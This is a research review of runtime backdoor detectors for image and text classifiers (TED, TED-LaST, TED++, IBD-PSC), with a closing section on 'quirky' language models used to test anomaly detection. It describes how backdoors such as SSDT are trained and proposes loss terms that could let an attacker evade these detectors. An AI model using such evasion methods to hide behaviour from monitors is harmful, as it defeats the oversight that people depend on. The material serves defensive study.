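Even a normal image won't have a rank of 1 at every layer. If distances at some early layer had nothing to do with class, the average rank would be 201/21, or about 9.6. A rank of 90 would occur by chance at such a layer about three times in a million, so it shows that the image is systematically closer to other classes than to the one the network predicts.

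Mo and colleagues chose ranks because raw distances from different layers are hard to compare. One layer may produce thousands of numbers and the next only a few hundred, but a rank of 5 means the same thing at both. The rank list is also short. The CIFAR-10 network gives 17 ranks per image, and 200 examples are enough to estimate how they normally vary. A Mahalanobis detector must estimate the covariance of the activations themselves, and 200 examples are far too few for that.

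The drawback of ranks is that they don't measure how far away the neighbors are. An input can be very far from every reference image and still get a rank of 1, as long as the nearest one belongs to the predicted class.

### Two images labeled "airplane"

Suppose a network has five layers and labels two images "airplane". One is a real airplane with ranks 3, 2, 1, 1, 1. The other is a cat with a trigger, with ranks 90, 60, 35, 4, 1. At the first layer, 89 reference images of other classes are closer to the triggered cat than any airplane is. By the last layer, its nearest neighbor is an airplane, so a detector that used only that layer would not flag it.

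To judge these ranks, the detector needs to know what is normal at each layer. Suppose the reference images have the following means and standard deviations. The "standardized" columns show how many standard deviations each rank is from the mean:

| Layer | Normal mean | Normal standard deviation | Airplane | Standardized | Triggered cat | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 3 | −0.5 | 90 | 8.2 |
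| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | −0.6 | 60 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 35 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the normal trajectories vary most. Along one direction, all the ranks might rise together, as they would for an unusual picture of an airplane. The detector then gives more weight to deviations along directions that normally vary little.

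Mo and colleagues used an existing software library for this step. In the version that Zhao published as *Source code for pyod.models.pca*, the default score is

$S(z) = \sum_j \dfrac{\lVert z - v_j \rVert}{w_j}$

where $z$ is the standardized trajectory, $v_j$ is the $j$-th direction as a vector of length 1, and $w_j$ is the share of the normal variance along it. Because each $v_j$ has length 1, each distance $\lVert z - v_j \rVert$ differs from the length of $z$ by at most 1. In the example, the standardized trajectories have lengths of about 1.4 for the airplane and 16.0 for the cat. The airplane's distances are therefore at most 2.4 and the cat's at least 15.0, so the cat's score is at least six times higher, whatever the directions are.

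For the same reason, the score of a strongly abnormal input mostly reflects how far its ranks are from their normal means. It depends little on the correlations between layers, which a Mahalanobis distance on the ranks would take into account. The order of the layers matters only because each layer has its own normal range. Reversing the cat's ranks to 1, 4, 35, 60, 90 would leave their sum unchanged but make the score much higher still, since a rank of 90 at the last layer is about 178 standard deviations above the mean.

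### An attack that ties the trigger to the image

To test the detector, Mo and colleagues designed a backdoor called SSDT (source-specific, dynamic-trigger), which combines two existing ways of making triggers harder to detect. A source-specific backdoor works only on one victim class. In their slides, they give the example of a trigger that makes a network read a stop sign as "60 km/h" but has no effect on other signs. A dynamic trigger differs from image to image. In SSDT, a second network generates a trigger for each image, and that trigger works only on that image.

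The attacker controls the whole training process and trains both networks together. Each training step uses one of four tasks, chosen at random:

- **Clean:** an ordinary image with its correct label.
- **Backdoor:** an image of the victim class with its own trigger and the attacker's target label.
- **Laundry:** an image of another class with its own trigger and its correct label.
- **Cross:** an image with a trigger made for a different image, and its correct label.

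With ten classes, the clean task is used in ten steps out of twelve and the backdoor task in one, while the laundry and cross tasks share the remaining one. These last two tasks prevent the network from treating the trigger alone as a sign of the target class. The network has to combine the trigger with features of the victim class and the particular image, so triggered activations blend in better with normal ones. Qi and colleagues pursued the same goal by changing only the training data.

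On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network gave the target label to 98.4% of triggered victim images and classified 93.4% of triggered images from other classes correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 93.7%, compared with 94.5% for a network without a backdoor.

### Results on images

Mo and colleagues compared TED with several other runtime detectors. Beatrix, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, measures how strongly pairs of features activate together and compares the result with that for clean images of the predicted class. SCAn, one of the clustering methods that Qi and colleagues evaded, checks whether a class's activations look like a mixture of two groups. STRIP overlays other images on the input and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, because a strong trigger keeps forcing the same prediction.

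Each test used 2,000 triggered images of the victim class, 1,000 ordinary images, and 1,000 images of other classes with triggers that had no effect. Mo and colleagues set every threshold for 5% false alarms on ordinary images. In each cell below, the three figures are for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs:

| Detector | SSDT images caught | False alarms, ordinary images | False alarms, triggers without effect |
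|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 100%, 100%, 100% | 5.0%, 5.5%, 4.6% | 1.3%, 4.0%, 0.9% |
| Beatrix | 82.5%, 90.0%, 100% | 4.6%, 4.2%, 4.1% | 4.3%, 46.7%, 62.6% |
| SCAn | 44.0%, 36.5%, 99.5% | 5.0%, 5.0%, 5.0% | 5.0%, 5.0%, 5.0% |
| STRIP | 0.5%, 0%, 0.5% | 5.5%, 6.0%, 5.5% | 4.0%, 7.0%, 4.0% |

STRIP failed because overlaying a second image breaks the link between the trigger and the image it was made for. It could not separate clean from backdoored inputs on MNIST even when Mo and colleagues overlaid only images from the victim class, a class that a real defender would not know.

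SSDT was a favorable test for TED, since Mo and colleagues designed the attack to break the assumptions behind the other detectors. On attacks those detectors were built to handle, TED did about as well as they did or slightly worse. Against an earlier dynamic-trigger attack on CIFAR-10, TED caught 91.6% of triggered images and Beatrix caught 99.0%. Against a source-specific attack with a fixed trigger, also on CIFAR-10, TED had a 2.0% false alarm rate when catching 99% of triggered images, compared with 0.48% for SCAn. However, SCAn needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable, whereas TED can flag the first one. Against a third attack, whose trigger consists of pieces of ordinary images, TED caught 94.7% at a 5% false alarm rate and Beatrix caught 92.1%.

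TED also worked on larger images, although for these Mo and colleagues gave it 200 reference images per class instead of 20. Its AUROC against SSDT was 0.997 on 100 ImageNet classes and 0.930 on photographs of 83 celebrities' faces. When they fitted the detector on ten ImageNet classes and applied it to ten different ones, it caught 93.5% of triggered images with 3.5% false alarms. This suggests that normal trajectories look similar across classes.

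The choice of layers mattered little in deep networks. Accuracy mostly stayed above 90% when TED used only a random quarter of the convolutional layers, the ones that scan an image for local patterns. In a four-layer network, though, AUROC against the third attack was 0.742 with the convolutional layers alone and 0.985 with all the layers.

### A mismatch between appearance and label

The images in the last column of the table carry a trigger, but the network classifies them correctly. Beatrix flagged about half of them on CIFAR-10 and more on GTSRB, so it was reacting to the trigger's effect on the activations. TED flagged very few, because an image that starts and ends among the stop signs has low ranks throughout. A security team might prefer Beatrix's alarms, since someone is presenting triggers to the system. For detecting abnormal processes, TED's behavior is closer to what a defender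 wants, because it mostly ignored a visible anomaly that did not change the outcome.

But a high rank at an early layer only means that the input resembled other classes before the network assigned its label. Ordinary mistakes probably often produce the same pattern. When a network labels a clean photograph of a cat "dog", the image may well start among the cats and end among the dogs. At the backdoored CIFAR-10 network's accuracy, about 13 of the 200 reference images would be misclassified, and the defender would treat their trajectories as normal when fitting the detector.

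TED could also miss an abnormal process that produces the expected label. If a trigger makes the network use a completely different mechanism to label an airplane "airplane", the image may stay close to other airplanes at every layer. The same problem arises in the example of the diamond in the vault.

### False alarms when there is no backdoor

TED sets its threshold the same way whether or not the model contains a backdoor. The defender chooses a share $\alpha$ of the reference inputs to reject, normally 5%, and the software sets the threshold so that this share scores above it. With 200 reference images, TED flags the ten with the highest scores, even if nothing is wrong with the images or the model. New normal inputs have similar scores, so TED will flag roughly 5% of those too.

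Lowering $\alpha$ reduces false alarms. With $\alpha$ between 1% and 5%, TED still caught more than 92.5% of SSDT images on all three datasets. But a detector that rejects a fixed share of inputs will always reject some, even when all of them are normal.

Mo and colleagues therefore tried another rule on CIFAR-10, which flags an input only if its score is more than four standard deviations above the mean for normal images. The detector flagged 0.7% of normal images on a model without a backdoor and caught 92.4% of triggered images on a backdoored one. The number of alarms now depends on how unusual the inputs are, but the rule doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. If the scores followed a Gaussian distribution, about one normal image in 30,000 would exceed the threshold, whereas about one in 140 did in this test.

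Reporting this figure was unusual. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that most did not discuss how the defense affects a clean model.

### Toxic tweets

Mo and colleagues also tested TED on BERT models that classify tweets as toxic or not. They used two backdoors in which the attacker alters only the input vector of one trigger word, with or without the original training data. They took activations from the word embeddings, the self-attention layers and the dense layers, and recorded the ranks of several nearest neighbors, rather than just one, at each layer.

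| Backdoor | Detector | Triggered tweets caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With training data | TED | 92.1% | 21.0% |
| | DAN | 93.4% | 30.1% |
| | STRIP | 95.0% | 66.1% |
| Without training data | TED | 94.5% | 19.0% |
| | DAN | 93.5% | 21.4% |
| | STRIP | 95.0% | 48.9% |

TED had the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged about one normal tweet in five, which would be far too many for most uses. Its average AUROC was 0.929 for the first backdoor and 0.954 for the second. DAN, the Mahalanobis-based detector, again did worse than in its inventors' tests. The attacks and settings differed, so neither set of results is a definitive ranking of the two methods.

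The small number of classes may explain part of the drop from images to tweets. At a layer that doesn't separate the classes, the nearest neighbor from the predicted class ranks about tenth on average with ten equally common classes, and about second with two. A triggered tweet therefore gets a clearly abnormal rank only at layers where toxic and harmless tweets form separate groups. At other layers, normal and triggered tweets both have ranks close to 2. Recording several neighbors provides more information but doesn't remove the problem.

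TED also needs a predicted class. A language model that writes free text has no short list of classes, so anyone applying TED to such a model must choose a substitute for them.

### Attempts to evade the ranks

Attackers who know about TED would try to give triggered inputs low ranks at every layer. Mo and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot optimize the ranks directly because they change in jumps and have no usable gradient. They instead tried three substitutes, each of which adds a term to the loss that the attacker minimizes when training the backdoored model:

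- The first term penalizes a triggered image if its nearest neighbor from the target class is farther away than its nearest neighbor from any other class.
- The second pulls the triggered activations at the last hidden layer toward the center of the target class.
- The third makes the triggered activations match those of clean target images at the first few layers.

The attacks kept their success rate above 99%, but TED caught every triggered image, with an AUROC of 0.99. Under the third attack, the ranks became abnormal in the middle layers, which the added term did not cover.

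These tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The second and third terms each control ranks in only part of the network, so ranks elsewhere can still reveal the attack. The first term comes closest to what an attacker needs, since it falls to zero when the rank is 1, but Mo and colleagues do not state at which layers they applied it. They gave each added term a weight of 1 and tried no other value. They report that the total loss decreased, but not how much of the decrease came from the added term.

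All three tests used MNIST, which may be an especially hard dataset for this attacker. Handwritten digits of different classes differ clearly in their pixels, so a triggered digit probably starts far from its target class. Photographs of different objects overlap much more in the early layers, so the attacker has less to hide.

The lack of a gradient is also a familiar obstacle. Sitawarin and Wagner had evaded deep k-nearest neighbors by replacing its vote with a smooth function, and the same approach applies to a rank. Let $d_T$ be the distance to the nearest image of the target class, and let $d_r$ be the distance to a reference image $r$ of any other class. An attacker could minimize

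$\tilde K = 1 + \sum_{r} \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-a(d_T - d_r)}}$

where $a$ controls how sharp the steps are. Like the smoothed vote, this quantity shows the attacker whether a small change helped, even when the real rank stays the same.

An SSDT attacker controls the training and could include this quantity for every layer at once, using their own clean images in place of the defender's reference set. Mo and colleagues did not try this. It might fail, because a triggered stop sign would have to resemble a speed limit sign from the first layer onward while the network still classified other stop signs correctly. They acknowledge that an attack would defeat TED if it kept triggered activations among those of the target class at every layer. TED assumes only that triggered and clean inputs differ at some layer, which is weaker than assuming they differ at one chosen layer.

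In a fourth test, Mo and colleagues had the attacker mislabel a share of the clean training images so that images of the victim class would gather around the triggered ones under the target label. TED still caught every triggered input until that share exceeded 20%. With half the images mislabeled, it caught 50%, but the model's accuracy on the target class had also dropped to 50%. Mo and colleagues describe this detection rate as random guessing, which is too harsh if the false-positive rate was still near 5%, since random flagging would then catch only 5%. They also argue that standard methods would easily find so many wrong labels, but those methods need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. That user could still notice the low accuracy by testing the model on the clean reference images.

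This evaluation was fairly thorough by the standards of the field. Only about 58% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered an adaptive attacker, and more than 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10. But Le, Zhang and colleagues point out in *TED++* (2025) that Mo and colleagues tested TED on only four image attacks, all with conspicuous triggers. The four did not include the attacks by Qi and colleagues, which were already public and directly targeted latent separability.

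TED has performed less well in tests by other groups. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports that TED caught fewer than 10% of triggered images in four of nine settings and 93% in the best one. *TED-LaST* (2025) and *TED++* describe further failures and propose changes to how TED computes and compares ranks.

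## Two repairs to rank tracking: TED-LaST and TED++

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) can fail in two ways. An attacker can poison the training data so that triggered inputs have only slightly unusual ranks, which look like ordinary variation. A triggered input can also lie far from all normal data and still have a low rank, because ranks record which reference inputs are closest but not how close they are. TED-LaST, published in June 2025, makes the detector more sensitive to small changes in rank. TED++, published in October 2025, adds a check on distance.

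### Small changes in rank

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the attacks that Qi and colleagues built to suppress latent separability, weaken the network's response to the trigger in two ways. Some triggered training images keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone doesn't predict the target class. The attacker also puts only part of the trigger in each triggered training image and saves the complete trigger for after training. *TED-LaST* finds that triggered images then stay close to the target class at many layers, with small deviations that TED tends to miss.

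The paper measures how much an input's ranks move with the *cumulative topological distance*, which adds up the changes in rank from each layer to the next:

$\mathrm{CTD}(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \left| K_{\ell+1}(x) - K_\ell(x) \right|$

The airplane with ranks 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 has a distance of 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. The triggered cat with ranks 90, 60, 35, 4, 1 has a distance of 30 + 25 + 31 + 3 = 89. When the ranks never rise, as in these two examples, the distance is the first rank minus the last. It is larger when the ranks go up and down, so 3, 9, 2, 8, 1 gives 26. An input whose rank stayed at 40 in every layer would have a distance of 0, even though such an input would be very unusual.

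Under all the adaptive attacks that *TED-LaST* examined on CIFAR-10, triggered images tended to have larger distances than clean images of the target class. The paper uses this distance to show that the ranks still contain a signal, and later to pick out the triggered images that are hardest to detect, but the detector doesn't use it as its score.

### One detector per class

TED fits a single model of normal trajectories to reference inputs from all classes. Suppose that at some middle layer, airplanes have a mean rank of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Cats are easily confused with dogs, so they have a mean rank of 14 with a standard deviation of 8. If the reference set has equal numbers of both, the combined mean is 8 and the combined standard deviation is about 8.3. A triggered image labeled "airplane" with a rank of 10 is then 8 standard deviations above the mean for airplanes alone,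 but only 0.2 above the combined mean.

TED-LaST therefore fits a separate detector for each class, using the reference inputs that the network assigns to that class. It checks a new input only with the detector for the input's predicted class. In tests on Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, AUROC was highest when the detector used reference images from the predicted class alone. Adding images from one unrelated class lowered AUROC the most, and each further class lowered it by a smaller amount.

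The drawback is that each detector has fewer examples to learn from. *TED-LaST* used 200 reference images per class on CIFAR-10, or 2,000 in all, compared with the 20 per class that Mo and colleagues used in their main CIFAR-10 tests of TED.

### Weighting the layers

TED-LaST also gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well. For each layer, it links every reference image to its nearest neighbors, about 45 of them when there are 2,000 images. It then checks whether images of the predicted class link mostly to one another. The measure is *modularity*, which comes from the study of networks such as friendships:

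$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \left[ \dfrac{E_i}{m} - \left( \dfrac{k_i}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$

Here the two groups are the predicted class and everything else, $m$ is the number of links, $E_i$ is the number of links inside group $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of link ends that belong to group $i$. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance. The weights are the modularities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose airplanes are a tenth of the reference set and a layer has 100 links:

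| Layer | Links between airplanes | Links between other images | Mixed links | Modularity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 86 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |

The detector multiplies each rank by its layer's weight. An image with ranks 60, 20 and 3 therefore becomes 0, 11.1 and 3.

The layer with the lowest modularity always gets a weight of 0, so any useful information in its ranks is lost. Early layers usually separate the classes least, and in those layers a triggered image of a cat still looks most like a cat. Even so, *TED-LaST* reports that the weights raised AUROC, especially for triggered images with a small cumulative distance.

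It is less clear how the weights produce this gain. TED-LaST uses the same software library as TED, and by default that library standardizes each layer's ranks before scoring them, which cancels the weights. For example, a rank of 10 at a layer with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 is three standard deviations above the mean. A weight of 0.5 changes those numbers to 5, 2 and 1, but the rank is still three standard deviations above the mean. The weights can therefore help only if the detector skips standardization, or if the gain comes from dropping the layer with weight 0. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to check which is the case.

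### TED-LaST's results

The main results are F1 scores, defined as $2PR/(P + R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is the true-positive rate. F1 is high only when both are high. Each test used 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images, so readers can calculate the true-positive and false-alarm rates from the published scores. The target false-alarm rate was 5%.

| Data and attack | Detector | F1 | Triggered images caught | False alarms |
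|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | TED | 69.4% | 57% | 8% |
| | TED-LaST | 93.7% | 93% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | TED | 79.3% | 70% | 7% |
| | TED-LaST | 92.9% | 91% | 5% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | TED | 95.4% | 96% | 5% |
| | TED-LaST | 96.7% | 97% | 4% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | TED | 60.1% | 45% | 4% |
| | TED-LaST | 98.0% | nearly 100% | 4% |

In three of the four cases, TED-LaST catches far more triggered images without raising more false alarms. Half of the test images carried triggers, so the F1 scores would be much lower in ordinary use, where triggers are rarer.

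*TED-LaST* also tested attacks that add a third trick, in which the same trigger leads to different target classes depending on the image's original class or the trigger's strength. Across 12 combinations of tricks on CIFAR-10, TED-LaST always had a higher F1 score than TED. In its worst case, it caught about 80% of triggered images, while TED caught 44%. On GTSRB, TED already scored at least 95%, and TED-LaST improved on it by at most about two points. On 100 ImageNet classes, TED-LaST's F1 ranged from 87.1% to 98.1%, but the paper gives no results for TED.

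The backdoored CIFAR-10 networks in these 12 tests classified only 78% to 86% of clean images correctly. Ordinary mistakes can also produce abnormal ranks, so more accurate networks might give different results.

### Close to the right class, far from everything

If a defender has only five reference images per class, a separate detector for each class would have to learn normal trajectories from those five. Le and colleagues designed TED++ for defenders with this little data, and they found that many of TED's failures occur because it ignores distance.

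Normal activations occupy thin regions of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they have a lot of empty space around them. Suppose every normal airplane has another airplane within a distance of 3, and a triggered cat is 9 away from the nearest airplane and 10 away from everything else. Its rank is 1, the same as a real airplane's, although no normal input is near it. With few reference images, the gaps between them are larger and ranks become less reliable.

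Le and colleagues illustrate this with an attack called Trojan on CIFAR-10. In the layers they plotted, triggered images started among the normal ones and drifted away. At a later layer, most were clearly outside the normal region but still had the lowest possible rank. By the last layer shown, they had moved back among the normal images.

TED++ estimates how thick the normal region is at each layer, and gives the worst possible rank to any activation outside it:

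1. For each class, find the new input's nearest reference inputs. With $m$ reference inputs per class, TED++ uses half of them, rounded up.
2. Measure the largest distance between any two of the selected inputs in the same class, and take the largest value over all classes as the radius $\tau_\ell$.
3. Find the distance from the new input to the nearest reference input of its predicted class.
4. If this distance is greater than $\tau_\ell$, set the rank to the size of the reference set. Otherwise keep the ordinary rank.

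Suppose there are 50 reference images and a triggered image has ranks 12, 4, 1, 1, 1. If it is outside the normal region at the third and fourth layers, its ranks become 12, 4, 50, 50, 1. The two ranks of 50 make the anomaly obvious, even though the image is back in the normal region by the last layer.

The published formula for the radius can't be exactly what the experiments used. With two reference inputs per class, half is a single input, and the largest distance within a group of one is zero, so every new input would count as outside. Elsewhere Le and colleagues describe the radius as the distance from the nearest reference input to its own neighbors, which avoids the problem and may be what their software computes.

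TED++ also computes its final score differently from TED. It finds the main directions in which normal trajectories vary, reconstructs each new trajectory from those directions alone, and uses the squared error as the score. Suppose normal ranks at two layers always rise and fall together. The trajectory (4, 4) then has an error of 0. The closest match for (4, 0) is (2, 2), so its error is 4 + 4 = 8. But (50, 50) also has an error of 0, so by this formula the score can be low for an input that is far outside the normal region at every layer, if normal ranks tend to rise together.

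Because of its distance check, TED++ also reacts to activations far from normal data, whatever the label, so it may flag harmless but unfamiliar inputs that TED would have passed.

### Results with five reference images per class

Le and colleagues compared TED++ with TED and several other detectors on nine attacks. The strongest of the other detectors was *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which alters the network and checks whether its prediction stays the same, instead of comparing activations with a reference set. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which bring activations to a standard scale and then multiply and shift them by learned amounts. IBD-PSC increases these learned amounts by half in the last few such layers. It makes five altered networks, each with one more altered layer than the one before.

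The anomaly score is the average confidence that the five networks give to the original prediction, and IBD-PSC flags any input that scores above 0.9. A triggered image might get confidences of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.95, which average 0.97. A normal image might get 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.42. The method works because large activations tend to push a backdoored network toward the attacker's target class, so normal images lose their original labels while triggered images, which were already assigned to that class, keep theirs.

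These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10, with five reference images per class for TED and TED++:

| Attack | Trigger | TED | TED++ | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Blend | Faint overlaid image | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.995 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 0.864 | 0.996 | 0.886 |
| Adap-Blend | Overlaid image, in pieces during training | 0.623 | 0.931 | 0.859 |
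| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.974 |
| Trojan | Pattern computed from the network | 0.629 | 0.942 | 0.965 |
| IAD | Different for each image | 0.815 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| TaCT | Fixed, works on one class | 0.686 | 1.000 | 0.834 |
| SSDT | Different for each image, works on one class | 0.925 | 0.998 | 0.485 |
| Average | | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.888 |

TED++ has the best average because it doesn't do very badly on any attack. IBD-PSC beats it on five of the nine attacks but does no better than chance on SSDT, probably because SSDT's trigger has to combine with features of a particular image, and altering the network disrupts that combination. TED does better than TED++ on Blend and WaNet, so the distance check sometimes loses information.

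On GTSRB, the average AUROC was 0.907 for TED, 0.958 for TED++ and 0.837 for IBD-PSC. TED++ scored below TED on BadNets and SSDT, and below IBD-PSC on BadNets and Trojan. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, TED averaged 0.693, TED++ 0.892 and IBD-PSC 0.821 over four attacks. IBD-PSC was best on three of these, with AUROCs between 0.951 and 1.000, but scored 0.335 on SSDT. TED++ reached only 0.792 on SSDT.

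TED++ holds up well as the reference set shrinks:

| Reference images per class | CIFAR-10, TED | CIFAR-10, TED++ | GTSRB, TED | GTSRB, TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

Le and colleagues also left some classes out of the reference set. When the network predicts a missing class, TED++ replaces the prediction with the most probable class in the set. With 40% of the classes missing, average AUROC fell to 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and 0.869 on GTSRB. This substitution could hide an attack whose target class is missing. If the second most probable label for a cat image with the trigger is "cat", the detector compares the image with other cats, and its ranks may look normal.

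These figures are less precise than they look. When the reference set included every class, the published CIFAR-10 AUROCs for TED and TED++ on individual attacks were all multiples of 1/2,500, as they would be if each test used 50 triggered and 50 clean images. In a test that small, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, so sampling error could explain the smaller differences between detectors, though not large ones such as 0.623 against 0.931. The paper's average F1 scores are wrong. It reports 0.958 for TED++ on CIFAR-10, but the nine individual scores average 0.921.

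### Running time

TED++ and TED do a similar amount of computation per reference image, so TED++ saves computation mostly by using fewer reference images. With five per class on CIFAR-10, it computes 50 distances at each layer, compared with 2,000 in TED-LaST's tests. Le and colleagues report that TED++ takes about as long per input as earlier detectors, but warn that it could require a lot of computation in very deep networks.

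IBD-PSC needs five extra passes through the network instead. Hou and colleagues describe the added time as negligible, assuming the defender keeps all five altered networks in memory and runs them together. Even this information is unusual, since Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defenses almost never report execution time or memory use.

### Attacks on the repaired detectors

The results for TED-LaST and TED++ come mostly from attacks designed to beat older defenses. *TED-LaST* combines existing poisoning techniques in new ways, but its attacker never optimizes against the separate class detectors or the layer weights. The nine attacks used to test TED++ all predate it.

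Le and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody has made triggered and normal activations completely inseparable, and that Qi and colleagues' doubts about latent separability were partly mistaken. They show that triggered images in Qi and colleagues' attacks are separable at most layers. But those attacks were aimed at defenses that use a single late layer, so an attacker who targeted every layer might still succeed.

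Such an attacker may find TED++'s distance check easier to work with than ranks, because distance changes smoothly. Someone who controls the training could add this penalty to the loss:

$\sum_{\ell} \max\left(0,\; d_\ell(x) - \tau_\ell\right)$

Here $d_\ell(x)$ is the distance from a triggered input to the nearest normal input of the target class. The penalty is zero when the input is inside the normal region at every layer, and otherwise its gradient gives the direction toward that region. The attacker would also have to keep the ranks low, for instance with the smooth approximation that works against neighbor votes. The network might be unable to satisfy both conditions and still classify clean images correctly, but neither paper tests this.

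Hou and colleagues tested an attack designed against IBD-PSC, which trained the network to keep classifying clean images correctly when its layers were altered. AUROC stayed above 0.93 in all but one setting, where it fell to 0.819. They suggest that detection mostly held up because the detector chooses which layers to alter after training, so the attacker usually prepares for the wrong ones. A different weakness of IBD-PSC is that clean images of the target class can also keep their labels when layers are altered, which leads the detector to flag them. Under the WaNet attack, it flagged 69% of those images, compared with 8% of clean images from other classes.

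### Independent evidence

All these methods come from overlapping groups. Leo Yu Zhang and Wei Luo worked on TED, TED-LaST, TED++ and IBD-PSC, and five of TED-LaST's six authors also worked on TED. Independent tests would be more convincing, but no other group seems to have published one for TED-LaST or TED++ by late 2026. No one has compared the two repairs with each other.

Results for TED vary widely, even between related research groups. Mo and colleagues found TED almost perfect against TaCT on CIFAR-10, but Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.743 with the same number of reference images per class. Part of TED++'s advantage may therefore depend on the choice of network or on how Le and colleagues set up TED.

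Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, independently tested TED and IBD-PSC, but for finding poisoned training images rather than judging inputs at runtime. On ordinary CIFAR-10 data, TED caught 88.4% of Adap-Patch images with 10.3% false alarms, and 86.2% of Adap-Blend images with 13.5%. These detection rates are much better than TED's in the TED-LaST tests, but the attacks may have been easier to detect in this test. Spectral signatures caught more than 83% of the poison from both attacks, compared with 10% to 13% when Qi and colleagues introduced the attacks.

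Lin and colleagues then made the training data unbalanced, with 200 times as many images in one class as in each of the others. TED's detection rate fell to 30.2% for Adap-Patch and 27.5% for Adap-Blend, with false-alarm rates of 22.6% and 28.9%. For Adap-Blend, it flagged clean images slightly more often than poisoned ones. IBD-PSC did little better, catching about a third of each attack's poisoned images with false-alarm rates of 23% to 26%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the imbalance distorts activations at every layer, which makes images from rare classes hard to tell from poisoned ones. A larger reference set would not correct that distortion. TED++'s tests with missing classes don't address it either, because they removed classes from the reference set and left the training data unchanged.

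Newer attacks cause further problems for the original detectors. In one test in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, TED caught only 5.2% to 6.5% of triggered images on three networks, about what random flagging would achieve at a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper suggests that its attack spreads small changes across all layers, so no layer shows a large shift in rank. TED-LaST's sensitivity to small changes might help here, but nobody has reported trying it. IBD-PSC also performed poorly against a new attack in *IU* (2026), with an AUROC of at most 0.75 in the reported tests at a poisoning rate of 0.39%.

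## Tests on language models trained to behave abnormally on cue

The text models in the TED tests sorted tweets into two classes, and a trigger word made them choose the wrong one. Safety researchers worry about a less conspicuous failure, in which a model usually works out the right answer but sometimes gets its answer in another way. Mallen and colleagues built a test for this using "quirky" language models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains one name and follow a faulty rule when it contains another.

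### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, which gave 96 quirky models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a particular rule when it mentions Bob. These are some of Bob's rules:

| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
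| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is greater than 0 |
| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes if the proposed answer appears in the accompanying passage |

The real sum of 52 and 31 is 83. Given 52 + 31 = 93, the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. Given 52 + 31 = 70, it should answer "false" for both, but for different reasons. The second case resembles the diamond in the vault, since the output looks fine and only the process behind it has changed.

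The detector's reference set contains only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. Difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number for sums, and on how small the city is for questions about cities. The detector must then tell Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter. This restriction imitates the real problem that people can check a capable model's answers only on questions they can answer themselves.

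Their detector based on small classifiers at every layer averaged an AUROC of 0.95 and was nearly perfect on most datasets. Its lowest AUROC, about 0.79, was on questions about who wrote a book, where fine-tuning had barely taught the models Bob's rule.

Mallen and colleagues note that a threshold may be hard to choose when the reference set consists of easy questions but the detector must also accept hard ones as normal. Later plots by EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, show that in a middle layer of a model trained on the city-population questions, Alice's hard questions lay well away from her easy ones. A threshold that rejects 5% of her easy questions could therefore reject far more of her hard ones, even if the detector scores every Bob question as more anomalous than every Alice question.

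### When the name gives the answer away

In the original test, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob". A detector could therefore get a perfect score by flagging any prompt without the word "Alice", whatever rule the model was following.

Johnston and colleagues made this harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on all 32 names and on questions of every difficulty, then divided the data for the detectors as follows:

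| | Reference set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Alice's only | Alice's and Bob's |
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Names | First four Alice-like names | Last twelve names of each kind |
| Questions | From the training data | From the evaluation data |

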